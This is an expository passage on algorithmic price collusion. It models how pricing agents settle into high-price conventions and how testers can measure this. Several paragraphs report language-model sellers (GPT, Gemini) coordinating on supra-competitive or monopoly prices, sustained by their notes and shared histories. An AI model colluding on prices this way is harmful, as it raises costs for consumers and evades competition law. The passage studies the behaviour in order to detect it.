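An analyst can include shared deviations in the tree method by giving each one its own weight. This can change the result for memoryless sellers. Xu and Zhao's Nash state is the only stochastically stable one because leaving it takes two simultaneous moves, whereas leaving any other absorbing state takes one. Suppose both sellers buy their software from one vendor, which sometimes tests a high price at both sellers at once. If the frequency of these joint tests is proportional to the exploration rate, each test counts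 as one move instead of two.

In the first worked example, four joint tests bring both sellers to the high price, and the sellers can settle in an absorbing state after each test. Each step from the Nash state to the high price now takes one move. A high-price state therefore ties with the Nash state, and the sellers spend a positive share of time in each in the limit.

*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) describes private lawsuits against developers of pricing algorithms and the competing firms that adopted them, and develops an empirical test for an unlawful agreement to adopt such algorithms. Calzolari, one of the economists behind the 2020 pricing experiments, cites an estimate that RealPage's software for landlords raised US rents by 3% and lowered occupancy. This estimate does not measure how often the software's customers changed their rents together, which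 the calculation above requires.

### Rules and markets that change

In real markets, demand, costs and competitors change, and providers replace their models, so transition probabilities do not stay fixed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that changes in demand and supply require sellers to recalculate their equilibrium strategy.

Such changes matter most when they are more frequent than transitions between conventions. Suppose that each period has a probability r of a reset, such as a model update, after which the stag hunters start at all-Stag with probability s and otherwise at all-Hare. Let u be the probability per period of leaving all-Stag through exploration and v the probability of leaving all-Hare. Then

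share of time at Stag ≈ (v + r × s) / (u + v + r)

At an exploration rate of 10%, the population leaves all-Stag about once in 350,000 periods and all-Hare about once in 1.5 trillion. If a reset is equally likely to lead to either convention, the shares are:

| Average time between resets | Share of time at Stag |
|---|---|
| No resets | one period in 4 million |
| 10 million periods | 1.7% |
| 350,000 periods | 25% |
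| 10,000 periods | 49% |

When resets are very frequent, the share approaches s, so the outcome depends on how agents behave just after a reset. The fixed opening prices of Gemini and Claude would then matter more than the number of exploratory moves needed to leave a convention.

An outside tester may not notice a reset. Lee collected the runs on two consecutive days and could not rule out that a provider had changed its model in between. The two days' results were similar for 10 of the 11 combinations of models, but for two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the collusion index rose from 0.05 on the first day to 0.65 on the second. Among 11 independent comparisons, at least one difference this significant would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the result is only weak evidence of a change.

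### Long histories as part of the state

For a language-model agent, the state of the Markov chain must include the history the agent can see and any notes it keeps. In Lee's market, prices can range from 0 to 5, and each agent sees four sellers' prices for 20 periods. If the sellers use whole cents, there are about 10^216 possible histories, compared with 225 situations in the 2020 experiments. The set of states is still finite, but it is too large for any analyst to list the absorbing states and compare the trees.

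Leaving the notes out would make the state smaller but omit something that affects pricing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes such notes as a source of continuity for an otherwise memoryless model. When Fish and colleagues erased GPT-4's notes after every period in a single-seller market, it found the monopoly price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it kept them.

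An analyst who tracks only current prices will see markets with the same prices behave differently. Q-learners cause a similar problem. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that their learners' strategies alone do not form a Markov chain, because the chance of switching strategies depends on the exact Q-values. They treat the strategies as the visible part of a hidden Markov model, in which the underlying process is Markov but the analyst observes only part of it.

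Lee's results show how strongly a run's early history can affect its later behavior. Markets with the same models and instructions settled at different levels of collusion and mostly stayed there. Lee divided periods 51 to 200 of each run into three parts and compared the collusion index across them. Differences between runs accounted for 75% to 99% of the variation, depending on the combination of models.

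### Field evidence on pricing software

Pricing software is common. Calzolari reports that surveys by national competition authorities since 2018 have found a prevalence of between 10% and 60%. The best-known evidence on its effects comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. Lee reports that margins in local markets with two competitors rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Calzolari gives the increase as 28%.

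This pattern counts against the idea that the software merely helps each station judge demand better, because a lone adopter should then benefit too. But the margin data do not show how the programs interact. Margins could have risen because the programs learned to punish price cuts, stopped exploring while prices were high, or followed fixed rules such as matching the rival. A shared vendor could also have moved both stations' prices together. Calzolari divides pricing algorithms into fixed rules, short-sighted learners, forward-looking learners and forward-looking learners with memory, and notes that even some simple ones can sustain high prices.

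Keppo and colleagues suggest that coordination may require similar algorithms, because their language model and Q-learner never settled on a common price. That would fit the German pattern, but so would the other explanations. Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, so researchers have to separate the software's effect from whatever led both competitors to adopt it.

Xu and Zhao call the German study indirect evidence of algorithmic collusion. They also observed in August 2026 that researchers still disagree about the mechanism even in simulations, where every Q-value can be inspected. Fish and colleagues avoid the question by adopting a broad definition from Abada, Harrington and colleagues, which covers any supra-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The German result could meet this definition if the software learns, but meeting it would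 not show whether the stations' programs punish each other.

### Measurements that can replace the limit

An analyst can measure how agents behave at their actual settings instead of taking exploration to zero. The most direct measure is the share of time they spend in each convention. If they rarely switch, many separate runs are more informative than a few long ones. Given the correlations Lee found, three 50-period parts of one run carry only as much information as 1.0 to 1.2 independent parts.

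Repeated runs may all start from the same point, as Gemini's did with its fixed opening price. A tester can vary the starting point by writing the opening history, for example with 20 periods at the competitive price in half of the runs and 20 at the monopoly price in the other half. If the two groups still differ at the end, the starting point matters over that horizon. A small number of runs can also miss an important outcome. Keppo and colleagues used ten runs for each condition. A convention that agents reach from 5% of starting points has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten runs, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

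Forced deviations can show what keeps a convention in place. A tester can save the history and notes, then continue the market from that point many times with a forced price cut and many times without one. The difference in profit shows whether the cut is profitable. Fish and colleagues used such restarts to test the effect of notes. The tests should include price rises, since the Q-learners studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reacted to a rise much as they did to a cut. Forcing several copies to deviate at once shows what a shared fault would do, but estimating how often such faults occur requires other evidence, such as records of updates and outages.

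Estimated switching times make it possible to calculate long-run shares from fairly short runs. Suppose a tester starts 50 runs at a high price and 50 at a low price. The first group spends 40,000 periods at the high price and leaves it ten times, or once per 4,000 periods. The second group spends 49,000 periods at the low price and leaves it twice, or once per 24,500. The long-run share of time at the high price is then

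4,000 / (4,000 + 24,500) = 14%

Two departures are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the first figure were exact, a 95% confidence interval for the second would put the share between 2% and 37%. More runs would narrow this range. The tester can also enter the estimated rates and how often providers update their models in the reset formula.

This calculation assumes that agents are equally likely to leave a convention however long they have been in it. That may not hold for language models. Gemini sellers in Lee's markets changed their price in half of periods 2 to 30 but in only 8% of later ones. A tester should therefore start counting departures after the agents have settled, and compare early departures with late ones.

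If departures from a convention are too rare to observe, an analyst can fit a model to faster cases and extrapolate, as Xu and Zhao did with their random walk. The analyst could then check the model's predictions against new simulations of the same learning rule. This is harder with language models, because nobody has an equally simple description of how their notes and histories lead them to switch conventions.
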